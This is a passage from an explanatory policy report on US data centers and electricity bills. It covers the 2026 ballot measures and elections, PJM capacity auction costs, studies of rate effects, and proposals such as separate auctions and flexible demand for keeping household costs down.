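A one-year halt has a more limited purpose than the Sanders bill. It gives a state time to write rules on matters such as electricity costs or water, and construction can resume even if Congress does nothing about AI.

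### The November 2026 elections

On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 47 local measures about data centers, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46, by Lundry's count. *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026) reports that Ballotpedia, which tracks elections, counted 40 wins in 41 measures. The only loss in either count was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for extra review of large industrial projects.

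Supporters of restrictions won about 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Citizens had put more than half of the measures on the ballot, according to Mahoney, so these towns were not a random sample of the country. But the result is close to that of a national NBC News exit poll, in which 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community.

On average, 79% of voters sided with restrictions when a ballot measure concerned a specific project, but only 51% did when it set a procedure for approving large developments. In Ashville, Ohio, about 80% voted to throw out the village's deal for two data centers, even though the deal included new generation from a gas plant. Supporters of the pledge can take some encouragement from Perry, Ohio, where 87% voted to make developers of very large data centers post a bond before they could get a tax break, a condition that still allows construction.

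It is harder to tell how much data centers affected votes for candidates. Reason headlined a 2026 article *It was a data center election after all*. NBC's exit poll offers some support for that view, since 56% of voters said AI and data centers had played at least a major part in their choice for Congress, but 89% said the same of the cost of living. In TrueDot's survey, only 3% named data centers as their most important issue.

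TrueDot also showed how much the question's wording matters. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. Lundry's conclusion that the election was about affordability, and that data centers were the part voters could see, seems more convincing than Reason's headline.

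Party loyalty also makes it harder to tell how opposition to data centers affected the vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says the opposition benefited Democrats because most opponents voted for them, but most of the 87% of Democrats who opposed a local data center would probably have voted for their party anyway. Most Republicans were also opposed, and they still voted mainly for Republicans.

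Even so, candidates who campaigned against data centers did well. Democrats with hard-line positions on them won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). The Republican governors of all three states had signed the pledge in July. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt approvals of new data centers.

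In Ohio's Senate race, Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Jon Husted by about five points after running ads that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio." Husted had led the Senate effort to pass the Ratepayer Protection Act, which stalled five weeks before the election, but his work on the bill evidently did not stop opponents from using the issue against him. Brown's win also came in a very good year for Democrats.

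Georgia voters gave Democrats a majority on the state's Public Service Commission, which sets electricity rates, for the first time in more than 20 years, according to Swartz (2026) in *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights*. Peter Hubbard kept his seat, and Shelia Edwards won another against Josh Tolbert, a Republican backed by more than $3 million from pro-industry groups. Climate groups raised more than $2 million for Democratic candidates. Krugman (2026) reported in *Blue Wave Trickled Down to Little-Known Utility Commissions* that Democrats also won utility commission races in some other Republican-leaning states.

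The Georgia result is awkward for supporters of the pledge because Georgia Power had made some of the firmest promises in the country. It had also frozen its basic rates and lowered bills over the summer. But the commission had earlier approved six rate increases in three years, which added $43 a month to the average household's bill. The $15 a month that Georgia Power promises from data center revenue is about a third of that increase and doesn't start until 2029.

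## Whether data centers have raised other customers' bills

At the March signing, Trump denied that data centers were raising electricity prices and then said that some had. The second statement fits the evidence better. Data centers have almost certainly raised household bills in parts of PJM's territory since June 2025. Nationally, most evidence up to 2024 shows no such effect, and rates generally rose less in states where demand grew faster.

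### PJM's capacity auctions

The clearest evidence is the price PJM pays power plants to be available in a future year. In the auction for the year beginning in June 2024, the price was $28.92 a day for each megawatt. It has been at least nine times as high in every auction since, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by New Jersey.

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates that data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost, and for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost of the last four auctions (Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026)). The table combines these estimates with the auction prices. Its costs for the year from June 2025 are the monitor's four-auction totals minus the costs of the three later auctions.

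| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Part due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | Not included | Not included |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

Monitoring Analytics gets these figures by comparing the cost of the actual auction with what it would have been if PJM's forecast of peak demand had included no data centers. It attributes the difference to data centers. The difference can be very large even if data centers add little to demand, because a higher price applies to all the capacity that PJM buys.

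Suppose PJM would buy 130,000 megawatts at $200 per megawatt-day without data centers, and has to buy 138,000 megawatts at $325 with them. The annual cost rises from $9.5 billion to $16.4 billion. The data centers pay about $0.9 billion of the increase for their own 8,000 megawatts. Other customers pay the remaining $5.9 billion, even though they would buy the same 130,000 megawatts either way.

The example also shows that households pay only part of the monitor's $29.4 billion, because data centers, factories and offices pay capacity charges too. PJM (2026) adds that the auction total overstates what customers pay, because some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price. Only the prices for the first two years in the monitor's total have reached bills so far.

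PJM agreed with its states' governors to cap the price in the last three auctions. The cap limits how much any new demand can add to the price, so the fall in the data centers' share in each auction doesn't mean their effect is fading. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a survey of earlier research for Columbia University supported by Google's charitable arm, puts the uncapped price at nearly $530 per megawatt-day in the December 2025 auction, the first with a large shortfall. The cap spared customers that price but did not produce more power plants. The latest auction, in July 2026, left PJM 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement.

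About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction was for data centers that had not been built but could open in time for the year the auction covered, Utility Dive reported. If some of them never open, other customers will have paid a higher price to prepare for demand that did not arrive. PJM's next auction, for the year beginning in June 2029, is scheduled for December 2026.

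### How the price reached households in Chicago

The effect is easiest to see in the fully restructured parts of PJM, where the auction price passes directly into default rates. RAP lists these as New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware, Maryland, Ohio, northern Illinois and Washington, D.C. In the Chicago area, the default supply rate rose from about 7 cents per kWh to about 10 in June 2025, which cost most households about $100 to $200 a year.

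A rough calculation shows that the auction alone could have had an effect of that size. Suppose a household uses 6,000 kWh a year and draws 2 kilowatts when grid demand peaks. It would pay about $21 a year for capacity at $28.92 per megawatt-day, and about $197 at $269.92. The $176 difference is 2.9 cents per kWh, very close to the increase in Chicago. If data centers caused 63% of the later cost, as the monitor estimated, they added about $125 to this household's annual bill.

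The next auction had a smaller effect because the price was already high. According to Energy Central, PJM expected it to add 1.5% to 5% to some customers' bills from June 2026, and thought bills could fall in two areas where the price had dropped. Both increases were smaller for customers of utilities with their own power plants.

### Other explanations for the jump in PJM

Few people dispute that capacity prices rose or that customers are paying them, but they disagree about how much of the increase data centers caused.

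PJM's rules are another possible explanation for higher bills. Before the auction for 2025–26, PJM changed how it estimates the amount each plant can contribute when the grid needs it. PJM's market monitor found that this change alone raised the cost of the auction by about $4.4 billion, or nearly 50%, Utility Dive reported. The monitor also found that the rules let power plant owners use their market power to raise prices.

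Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, they estimate that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells energy forecasts and shares the estimate's method only with subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check it. In *The capacity market crisis is a design problem*, Atlantic Council experts Greene and Willey (2026) blame a market that came to depend too heavily on short-term prices.

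These estimates can't be added together because they overlap. For 2025–26, the monitor's figures for data centers and for the new method total $13.7 billion, which would leave only $1 billion for everything else in a $14.7 billion auction. The overlap arises because the price rises sharply only when demand is high and supply is short. Suppose an auction costs $5 billion with either high demand or short supply alone, and $15 billion with both. Removing the data centers or restoring the old rules would then save $10 billion, so the same $10 billion could fairly be attributed to either one.

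Slow construction is also part of the reason prices rose. In July 2025, more than 46,000 megawatts of power plants had approval to connect to PJM's grid but had not been built. PJM (2025) cited permits, supply chains and changing project economics as obstacles. A year later, only 525 megawatts of new plants and improvements to existing ones won a place in the auction, even though high prices should attract new plants. If developers had been able to build faster, the same data centers would have raised prices less.

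Brent Nelson of the consultancy Ascend Analytics argues in *Why Blocking New Data Centers May Not Fix PJM's Price Crisis* that even without new data centers, other growth in demand "would still eventually cause the same capacity market cost increases," because prices have to rise far enough to pay for new plants. The market monitor partly agrees. In comments quoted by RTO Insider, it accepted that supply would have tightened eventually, but at a "relatively slow" pace that would have given the market time to respond.

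The two sides differ less than they seem to. If data centers brought forward an increase that would have come in 2032, households still paid it several years early, and they might have paid less if developers had used those years to build. Nelson's argument gives good reason to doubt that a ban on data centers would keep prices low forever, but it does little to show that data centers didn't raise current bills.

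### Transmission lines and local wholesale prices

According to an analysis cited by Rivera Rivota and colleagues, utilities charged customers in seven of PJM's 13 states, including Virginia and Ohio, $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects needed to connect data centers. Another $2.5 billion in similar projects was pending.

This is the most direct form of cost shifting, since the projects connect particular data centers. In the auctions, by contrast, every buyer pays the same price, so households can pay more even if no cost is misallocated. The $4.3 billion is probably the cost of the projects, not what customers pay in a year. Spread evenly over 40 years, it would be about $108 million a year before interest and the utilities' profit. That is small next to the capacity charges, though it adds up if utilities keep approving such projects every year.

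Data centers can also affect the wholesale price of energy nearby, because power lines can carry only so much electricity into an area. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that wholesale prices in areas near data centers rose by up to 20% relative to areas more than 150 miles away. This is a correlation, and data centers often cluster in fast-growing places where prices might have risen anyway. Utilities usually charge the same rates across a large territory, so a family beside a data center usually doesn't pay a 20% higher rate than a family elsewhere in the state.

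### Lower rates where demand grew

*Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, a peer-reviewed article by Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, compared states and examined the main influences on their electricity prices. Between 2019 and 2024, states where demand grew faster generally had smaller price increases, and in some of them prices fell after adjusting for inflation. If data centers usually raised rates, those states should have had larger increases.

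The likely explanation is the low-cost case of the hypothetical utility described earlier. Utilities were spending heavily to replace old equipment, which they would have done even without new customers. Where sales grew, they could spread that cost over more kWh. In California, New York and New England, sales fell, partly because households with solar panels bought less power from the grid, and this made price increases larger.

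LBNL's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), an update that the consulting firm Brattle Group prepared, extended the data to 2025. Average US rates rose 2.6% more than inflation between 2024 and 2025, according to Utility Dive's account. After adjusting for inflation, they were 3% higher than in 2019 but 6% lower than in 2010. In nominal terms, rates rose 33% for residential customers, 26% for commercial customers and 27% for industrial customers between 2019 and 2025.

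Households therefore did worse than businesses, but this alone doesn't show that households subsidized data centers, because spending on local poles and wires grew quickly and households pay more of that cost than large customers do.

Most of the states with the largest increases also fit poorly with the theory that data centers were to blame. After inflation, rates rose by more than 6 cents per kWh in California, more than 4 cents in Maine and more than 2 cents in New York, Massachusetts, Connecticut and Rhode Island. New Jersey and Maryland, where rates also rose by more than 2 cents, fit the theory better because they buy capacity through PJM.

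A comparison of states can't prove that growing demand lowered rates. Factories and data centers may have chosen states where power was cheap and likely to stay cheap, which would produce the same pattern. Beer and colleagues also note that PJM was an exception to the laboratory's result. The pattern may also be weakening, since rates in Virginia and Texas, which had fallen in earlier years when adjusted for inflation, rose in 2025.

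### A study of cause and effect

In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) studied the 48 contiguous states from 2015 to 2024 and concluded that data centers had modestly lowered residential rates. They tried to account for data centers choosing states with cheap electricity. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from utilities.

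The researchers needed something that influenced where companies built data centers but had no other connection to electricity prices. They chose the total length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which tend to run beside those highways. The researchers argue that, after accounting for each state's population and economic output, the 1947 plan should not affect electricity prices in any other way. They could then compare prices in states that had more data centers because of the highways with prices in similar states nearby.

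Their main estimate is that a 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered the average residential price by about 0.4%. They calculate that data center growth between 2019 and 2024 cut rates for the average household by 6%, but that calculation uses the estimate for the whole decade. Their estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone is half as large, which would make the cut a little under 3%.

The result depends heavily on using the highway plan to predict where data centers are located. When the researchers simply followed each state over time, the effect of data centers was close to zero. It was also zero when they looked only at year-to-year changes, which they take as a sign that the savings need time to appear. In their main estimate, the highway plan predicts data center locations only weakly. Using a statistical test designed for this problem, they could still rule out an increase in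 rates, but the likely decrease ranges from less than half to more than three times their estimate.

The plan also never changes, so the study could only compare states with one another, and they may differ in ways it did not measure. For example, a state with long highways usually has a lot of land, and land can make power plants cheaper to build.

Two other limits matter more for the dispute over PJM. The data end in 2024, before the jump in capacity prices reached households. They also cover only customers who buy electricity and delivery from the same company, so they leave out many people who have chosen a separate supplier. The omitted customers account for only 7% of residential sales nationally, but they live in the states that have opened their retail markets to competition, including several in PJM.

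Watten and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could reverse. They cite a backlog of gas turbine orders, transformer shortages, tariffs on solar panels and stalled federal approvals for wind and solar projects, all of which make new supply more expensive than it was during their study. They also warn of stranded costs if data center demand falls short of forecasts.

The result may differ in smaller areas. A Georgia Tech working paper cited by Beer and colleagues found that retail rates rose slightly, on average, in a group of US counties after their first data center opened. Beer and colleagues think researchers need to know more about how rates change and how regions differ before drawing firm conclusions. The county finding could be consistent with the highway study if a data center's neighbors pay for local upgrades while the savings go to customers across the state.

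Another study in the Columbia review compared what data centers pay with what it costs to serve them. It found that very large data centers in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi would at least cover their costs through 2030. A typical 100-megawatt data center paid about $3.4 million more than its costs in 2025, or roughly 0.4 cents per kWh if it ran at full power all year. That margin could disappear if new power plants cost more than the researchers expected.

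### Storms, fuel and old equipment

Data centers are one of many influences on bills, and in some states other influences matter far more. The table compares Chicago's increase with other estimates from Rivera Rivota and colleagues.

| Cause | Place | Effect on residential customers |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing and paying for wildfires | California | About 4 cents per kWh |
| Payments to owners of rooftop solar panels | California | Up to 2.5 cents per kWh |
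| Hurricanes in 2024 | Florida | 1.2 to 3.2 cents per kWh |
| Winter storms in 2024 | Central Maine Power's territory | About $20 a month |
| Capacity prices, partly due to data centers | Chicago area | About 3 cents per kWh |

Some of these costs last longer than others. Florida customers stop paying for a hurricane once the utility has recovered its costs, but wildfire spending in California continues every year.

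Replacing old equipment affects nearly every state. Utilities invested $50.9 billion in local distribution networks in 2023, 160% more than in 2003, and about 70% of the country's power transformers are at least 25 years old. Copper costs about 50% more than in 2016. Most spending on local networks has little to do with data centers.

Natural gas prices affect electricity bills because gas fuels 43% of US generation and often sets the wholesale price of power. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) attributes the changes in gas prices between 2021 and 2025 to extreme weather and rising exports of liquefied natural gas, and predicts that further exports will leave US customers more exposed to events abroad. Watten and colleagues estimate that generating power for data centers accounted for only about 2% of US gas consumption in 2024.

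Utilities had requested $18.6 billion in rate increases in 2026 by late July, more than the record $18.2 billion they requested in all of 2025, according to Latitude Media. The requests cover new demand as well as storm repairs, old equipment and fuel. Abe Silverman of Johns Hopkins told the outlet that it is hard to separate the cost of serving data centers from the cost of serving everyone else. He attributes almost all of the increase in PJM's capacity costs to data centers, but notes that utilities there were already investing in the grid before the AI boom.

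### Forecasts for 2030

In 2025 the consulting firm ICF forecast that residential customers could pay 15% to 40% more for electricity by 2030, depending on where they live. Critics of data centers often cite this range, but data centers account for only part of the forecast increase. ICF assumed that US electricity demand would grow by about 25% between 2023 and 2030, with data centers, new factories, electric heating and electric vehicles all contributing. Bills could rise less if demand grows more slowly or utilities can build more cheaply.

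ICF's forecast increase of 15% to 40% over five years is equivalent to between 2.8% and 7% a year. Residential rates rose by about 4.9% a year between 2019 and 2025, so the lower end of the forecast would be a slowdown.

In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of data centers by modeling the Texas grid in 2030 with and without 371 announced projects, which together would draw up to 38.9 gigawatts. They solved for the cheapest mix of new power plants, batteries and transmission lines to supply the projects, then calculated what households would pay from May to October, when demand in Texas is highest.

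With 2023 weather, the data centers added 1.64 cents per kWh, or $16.40 a month for a household using 1,000 kWh. Higher wholesale prices accounted for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for the rest. The increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents with the weather of other recent years. It fell to 0.92 cents if developers could build gas plants beside the data centers, instead of only at existing gas plant sites.

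The largest assumption is that companies will build everything they have announced, which is unlikely. But the effect doesn't shrink in proportion if they build less, since the increase due to wholesale prices was still 0.67 cents with a quarter of the announced demand, compared with 1.12 cents with all of it. The result covers only summer in one state, and households with fixed-price contracts would not pay the increase immediately. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that the favorable results from before 2025 will continue in Texas.

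### Why both findings can be true

The two sets of studies mostly cover different periods. Before 2025, many utilities had spare capacity, so new data centers could help pay for existing equipment. PJM then ran short of capacity, and each additional megawatt of demand became much more expensive for everyone. The same data center that could have lowered its neighbors' bills if built in 2018 therefore raises them if it opens in 2027.

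Researchers who compare states can also miss costs that cross state lines. Suppose two states buy capacity in the same market, and all the new data centers open in one of them. Their demand raises capacity prices, which adds 10% to household rates in both states. In the state with the data centers, the companies also help pay for the existing grid, which lowers rates by 4%. Rates rise by 6% there and by 10% in the other state. Someone comparing the two would conclude that data centers lower rates by 4%, even though households in both states pay more because of them.

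Data centers in one state could easily raise bills in another within PJM, where demand from Virginia's data centers affects the price New Jersey pays. Watten and colleagues found a small increase in neighboring states, but it was not statistically significant, and the highway plan was almost useless for predicting data centers in those states. Their study therefore can't settle whether data centers raise bills across a shared market.

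The case that data centers raised bills is strong for households in PJM that pay the auction price, though the amount depends on how much of the increase is attributed to PJM's rules and slow construction. The case is much weaker for households whose utilities own their power plants, and there is no good evidence that data centers caused most of the national increase since 2019. Wildfire costs in California and storm repairs in Maine would have raised bills in those states even without new data centers.

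## Whether bills can rise even if the companies pay their own costs

A company can pay the full cost of supplying its data centers and still leave other customers with higher bills, because in many electricity markets a large new buyer raises the price for everyone. The pledge treats payment by the companies as the way to protect those customers. Colman, Miller and Long (2026) reported in *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge* that energy experts told Politico the pledge was unlikely to prevent all of the price increases due to data centers.

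### One auction price for every buyer

A hypothetical region buys 100,000 megawatts of capacity at $100 per megawatt-day, so its customers pay $3.65 billion a year. New data centers then need another 5,000 megawatts. Their owners have promised to build power plants, but these won't open for several years. Until then the region has to accept offers from its most expensive existing plants, and the price rises to $300.

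The data centers pay about $550 million a year, the full market price of every megawatt they use. The original customers still buy 100,000 megawatts but now pay $10.95 billion, $7.3 billion more than before. A household that draws 2 kilowatts at the peak pays an extra $146 a year. Nearly all the extra money goes to the owners of plants that were willing to supply the region for $100.

When the companies' plants open and add 5,000 megawatts, the price can fall back to $100 if nothing else has changed. But customers would not get back the extra they paid during the wait, which would total $21.9 billion over three years. The new plants must also be reliable enough for the grid operator to count them as 5,000 megawatts. If it credits them with only 4,000, and each missing 1,000 megawatts adds $40 to the price, the original customers would keep paying $1.46 billion a year more than they did at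 the start.

The companies could instead sign contracts with nuclear plants that already supply the region. The contracts would cover the data centers' demand, but the region would have no more plants than before. Other customers would have to replace the 5,000 megawatts that the contracts took out of the auction, so the price would stay at $300 until somebody built new supply.

| Invented case | Price per megawatt-day | Original customers pay per year | Change |
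|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centers | $100 | $3.65 billion | None |
| Data centers open before their plants | $300 | $10.95 billion | +$7.3 billion |
| New plants add 5,000 megawatts | $100 | $3.65 billion | None |
| New plants add 4,000 megawatts | $140 | $5.11 billion | +$1.46 billion |
| Companies buy existing output instead | $300 | $10.95 billion | +$7.3 billion |

Customers whose utility owns its plants or has long-term contracts are partly protected. If contracts fixed the price of 75,000 of the original 100,000 megawatts at $100, the increase would be about $1.8 billion instead of $7.3 billion. PJM has suggested more long-term contracts for this reason. But according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, customers then take on more of the risk of a bad investment, which plant owners mostly bear now.

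### When a power plant is additive

The pledge's requirement for "new or otherwise additive" power seems to rule out the nuclear contracts in the example, but not contracts with old plants that would otherwise close. If 5,000 megawatts of old plants really were about to close, contracts that kept them open would protect other customers from a shortage.

High capacity prices make it less plausible that a plant was about to close. PJM's market monitor found that typical gas, wind and solar plants could cover the cost of staying open in 2025 at that year's auction price, but not at the previous year's. Data centers raise the price, which gives owners of old plants a reason to keep them open even without a contract with a technology company.

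A new plant may not add to total supply either, if it uses equipment that another developer would have bought. *Capacity Markets for Large Loads under Supply-Chain Constraints* (Liu and Mays, 2026) models two neighboring markets, based on PJM and New York, that compete for a limited supply of turbines and transformers. With a moderate equipment shortage and no special rule for data centers, developers built 5,615 megawatts in the PJM-like market. When data centers had to supply themselves, they built 3,590 megawatts and other developers built 2,025, for the same total.

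In that case, the companies would have kept their promise to build but added no supply. The result depends on the model's fixed limit on equipment. A company that paid to reopen a closed plant, or helped an equipment manufacturer expand, could still increase total supply.

### The wait for new plants

A data center can open in two or three years. Planning and permits alone take at least three and a half years for a conventional power plant, according to research cited in New Jersey's investigation. Gas projects in PJM took an average of 7.4 years to go from application to connection agreement. PJM has since reformed that process, but permits and equipment still cause delays. Even a company that starts work on a data center and a power plant on the same day may therefore rely on existing plants for years.

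PJM's market monitor wants large data centers to bring their own new generation before they can rely on the grid as other customers do. In the invented region, the price would then stay at $100, because the new supply would arrive with the new demand. But a company that could open a data center in 2028 might have to wait until 2031 for its plant, and the three years of lost business may be worth more to it than the cost of the plant.

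Some economists would question whether the price increase needs a remedy. Liu and Mays describe it as a "pecuniary effect," meaning that buyers pay more and sellers earn more without loss to society as a whole. The higher price also encourages developers to build new supply. On this view, protecting existing customers is a choice about who should have the money, and the principle that customers should pay the costs they cause isn't enough to justify that protection.

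That is a good argument about efficiency, but the pledge is a promise about household costs, so it is supposed to prevent such a transfer from households to plant owners. The signal to build is also weak when developers can't respond quickly. The environmental group NRDC estimated that only 7% of a projected $163 billion in PJM capacity payments through 2033 would support new supply, according to the New Jersey investigation.

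Liu and Mays found that requiring data centers to build their own supply brought no overall benefit under a moderate equipment shortage. Under the most severe shortage they tested, with a cap on auction prices, the requirement was worth $39 million a month. The cap kept the price of capacity below its true cost, and the requirement made data centers bear that cost. But it did nothing about shortages caused by other growth in demand, such as from electric heating.

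### Data centers that use less at the peak

Companies could avoid much of the wait by drawing less power from the grid during shortages. If all 5,000 megawatts of data centers in the invented region could switch off or run on their own generators at those times, the region would need no extra capacity and the price would stay at $100. If they could cut only a fifth of their demand, the price would be $260, and the original customers would still pay $5.84 billion a year more than at the start.

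According to the American Public Power Association, one study estimated that each gigawatt of data center demand adds $764 million in supply costs if the grid must always serve it in full. The study involved Camus and encoord, software companies that sell tools for planning grid connections. Utility Dive reports that the study projected a further saving of $326 million per gigawatt if data centers buy their own capacity as well as cut their power use. A 500-megawatt data center that did both could reach full operation in about two years, three to five years sooner than with an ordinary connection.

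In March 2026, Yury Dvorkin and Abe Silverman of Johns Hopkins University estimated larger savings for PJM as a whole if data centers connected on terms that let the grid cut their power. Total system costs would fall by an estimated $15 billion to $16 billion a year. Households would get only part of those savings because the figure covers the whole system.

PJM's market monitor strongly disagrees with this approach. Techstrong IT reported that the monitor called the idea that large data centers don't need new capacity "a regulatory fiction" and estimated that relying on it could add as much as $5.48 billion a year to capacity costs. The monitor said data centers typically need power 99.999% of the time, which allows only about five minutes of interruption a year. Latitude Media reported that critics accused the monitor of misunderstanding the proposals.

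A data center with enough batteries or generators can leave the grid without switching off its computers, so the 99.999% figure doesn't settle the argument. The monitor has a better point about how often data centers would have to do this. Monitoring Analytics (2025) argued that they would have to accept interruption whenever other customers needed the capacity those customers had paid for "at a reasonable energy price." A data center that cuts its use only in emergencies can still raise energy prices on ordinary hot afternoons.

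Liu and Mays also point out that a data center saves money by overstating how much it can cut its electricity demand, and that current penalties may be too small to discourage this. They valued a 20% cut at $9 million a month under a moderate equipment shortage and $20 million under a severe one, but they assumed that cutting demand costs nothing. The real cost could be high for a company that earns far more from computing than it spends on electricity.

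PJM's board proposed a combination of these remedies in July 2026. Large customers that connect after June 1, 2027, without new capacity of their own would be the first to lose power in a shortage. PJM would also leave some of their demand out of its capacity auctions, so that this demand would no longer raise the price for everyone else. But demand already in the forecast for the 2028–29 auction would stay in, so the plan would not undo the increases customers already face.

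PJM had itself argued against leaving such demand out. In a June letter to New Jersey's regulators, it said data centers would get largely reliable service without paying for capacity, and developers would have less incentive to build. This drawback of the plan is larger if shortages are rare, because a data center that loses power for ten hours a year would still use the region's plants for the other 8,750.

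### A separate auction for data centers

Joseph Bowring, who leads the market monitor, told Utility Dive that the companies cannot keep their pledge under PJM's current rules. He proposes a separate auction for data centers that don't bring their own generation, with 15-year contracts. In the invented region, the original customers would keep buying 100,000 megawatts at $100, and the data centers would pay whatever it cost to attract another 5,000 megawatts.

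The auction would have to accept only new supply. If existing plants could enter, their owners would sell to the data centers at the higher price, and ordinary customers would face the same shortage as before. Liu and Mays also warn that their estimates don't capture how separate buying affects later investment. Developers might stop building for ordinary customers if they expected regulators to keep those customers' price low indefinitely.

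Separate buying also leaves data centers and other customers in the same energy market. In the main case of a Texas model by Zhou and colleagues, data centers paid about $820 million of the $2.72 billion annual cost of reinforcing the transmission grid. Even if they had paid all of it, higher wholesale prices would have added about $11 to a household's monthly bill for 1,000 kWh.

New gas plants beside the data centers reduced that increase to less than $5 a month but did not eliminate it, mainly because the additional electricity cost more to generate. A company can pay the full cost of a new gas plant, but other customers will still pay more if that plant sets the market price in hours when a cheaper one used to.

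### Competition for turbines and gas

A data center with no grid connection can still affect household bills, because its power plant needs the same equipment and fuel as other power plants. S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026) reports that turbine orders may rise further in 2026 and that analysts expect higher gas and power prices. At the end of 2025, manufacturers worldwide had orders for 110 gigawatts of gas turbines but could make only 60 to 70, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in the New Jersey investigation. Large transformers take three to five years to arrive.

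Combined-cycle gas plants due to open in 2026 and 2027 cost roughly $1,100 to $1,400 per kilowatt. By early 2026, some estimates for new plants had reached $3,000. Replacing an old 500-megawatt plant that serves only a utility's existing customers would cost $700 million at $1,400 per kilowatt and $1.5 billion at $3,000. Those customers would pay the extra $800 million even if every data center had paid for its own turbines.

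Data centers are only part of the cause. Countries in the Middle East are switching from oil to gas, utilities are closing coal plants, and materials and labor cost more. Manufacturers plan to increase production, but they are cautious because they built too much capacity in the past.

Fuel prices can raise bills in the same way. A gas plant needs about 7 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas for each megawatt-hour. If demand from data centers raised the gas price by 50 cents per million Btu, electricity from that plant would cost about a third of a cent more per kWh, and families that heat with gas would also pay more.

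Requiring companies to build their own plants could worsen the competition for equipment. When Liu and Mays applied that rule to the PJM-like market under a severe equipment shortage, the neighboring market lost all 203 megawatts that developers would have built there. If the neighbor was already very short of power, it lost up to $28.5 million a month, while the PJM-like market gained $59.2 million in the same case. A rule that protects households in Ohio could therefore hurt households in New York. Flexible demand caused almost no harm to the neighboring market in the model because it needs no extra turbines.

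### Lines that serve several customers

Most large grid upgrades have several causes. Suppose a $600 million line would have been needed in 2036 anyway, and a data center makes the utility build it in 2028. At 7% interest, building it eight years early costs about $250 million. The company could pay that amount and fairly say it had covered the cost it caused. Other customers would still start paying for the rest of the line eight years sooner.

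Charging whichever customer makes the upgrade necessary can also be unfair. If nine data centers use up the spare capacity on a line and the tenth needs a new one, charging the tenth for the whole line means the other nine pay nothing for it. But charging all ten means reopening agreements that the first nine signed years earlier. Monitoring Analytics notes that in PJM, all customers pay an allocated share of the cost of transmission upgrades for large data centers.

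In Zhou and colleagues' model, putting power plants next to data centers reduced the cost of reinforcing the transmission grid by only about 13%, from $32.4 billion to $28.3 billion. The grid still had to keep working if any one line failed.

Flexible demand can even shift these costs to households. Texas divides transmission costs according to how much power customers use at four summer peaks. When Zhou and colleagues left data centers out of the peak demand used for this calculation, the typical household's charge for the upgrades rose from 0.52 to 0.75 cents per kWh. Data centers that switched to their own generators during those peaks could cause a similar shift while keeping their promise to help during shortages. A 2025 Texas law requires the state to review how it divides transmission costs.

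FERC ordered regional grid operators in June 2026 to revise their rules so that data centers pay for the equipment built to serve them. But it left states responsible for preventing cost shifting among retail customers. Silverman told Latitude Media that "no state can protect themselves entirely from higher market costs associated with data centers."

### Contracts shorter than the life of a plant

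When a contract ends before a power plant is paid off, the remaining debt can be more than the plant is worth. Suppose a utility spends $3 billion on a 1,000-megawatt gas plant and recovers $100 million a year before interest. If the data center leaves after 15 years, the other customers owe the remaining $1.5 billion. If construction costs have fallen back to $1,400 per kilowatt by then, a new plant of the same size would cost $1.4 billion, less than what they owe on the old one.

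But if power is scarce when the contract ends, the plant may be worth more than the remaining debt, and other customers could benefit.

The utility could recover the whole cost during the contract by charging $200 million a year. That would protect other customers, but the company would pay twice as much each year, and those customers could end up with a plant that has 15 years of useful life left for free. Data centers could instead contract directly with the owners of new plants. New Jersey's investigators think this is the best way to keep existing customers from paying for data centers that close or never open. It moves the risk to the plant's owner, who will probably charge more for taking it.

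### How many announced data centers may never open

Developers have asked for far more power than they are likely to use. Wood Mackenzie estimates that utilities and grid operators will commit to supplying only about 28% of the 1,066 gigawatts requested for US data centers, according to Techstrong IT. That would still be almost 300 gigawatts. In Texas, requests to connect data centers total five times the grid's peak demand, according to the Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update* (2026).

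Many requests are duplicates. McKinsey's *Powering AI* explains that companies apply in several places to see which can supply power first, and small developers try to secure connections to sell to richer companies. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many data centers companies actually want.

Estimates for planned projects are less extreme. Fortune (2026) quotes an analyst who found that only a third of them were under active development and expected many of the rest never to open. In *Data center construction delays grow*, Hiar (2026) reported Sightline Climate's estimate that 30% to 50% of the data centers due in 2026 would be delayed or might never open. Those projects represented 16 gigawatts of demand.

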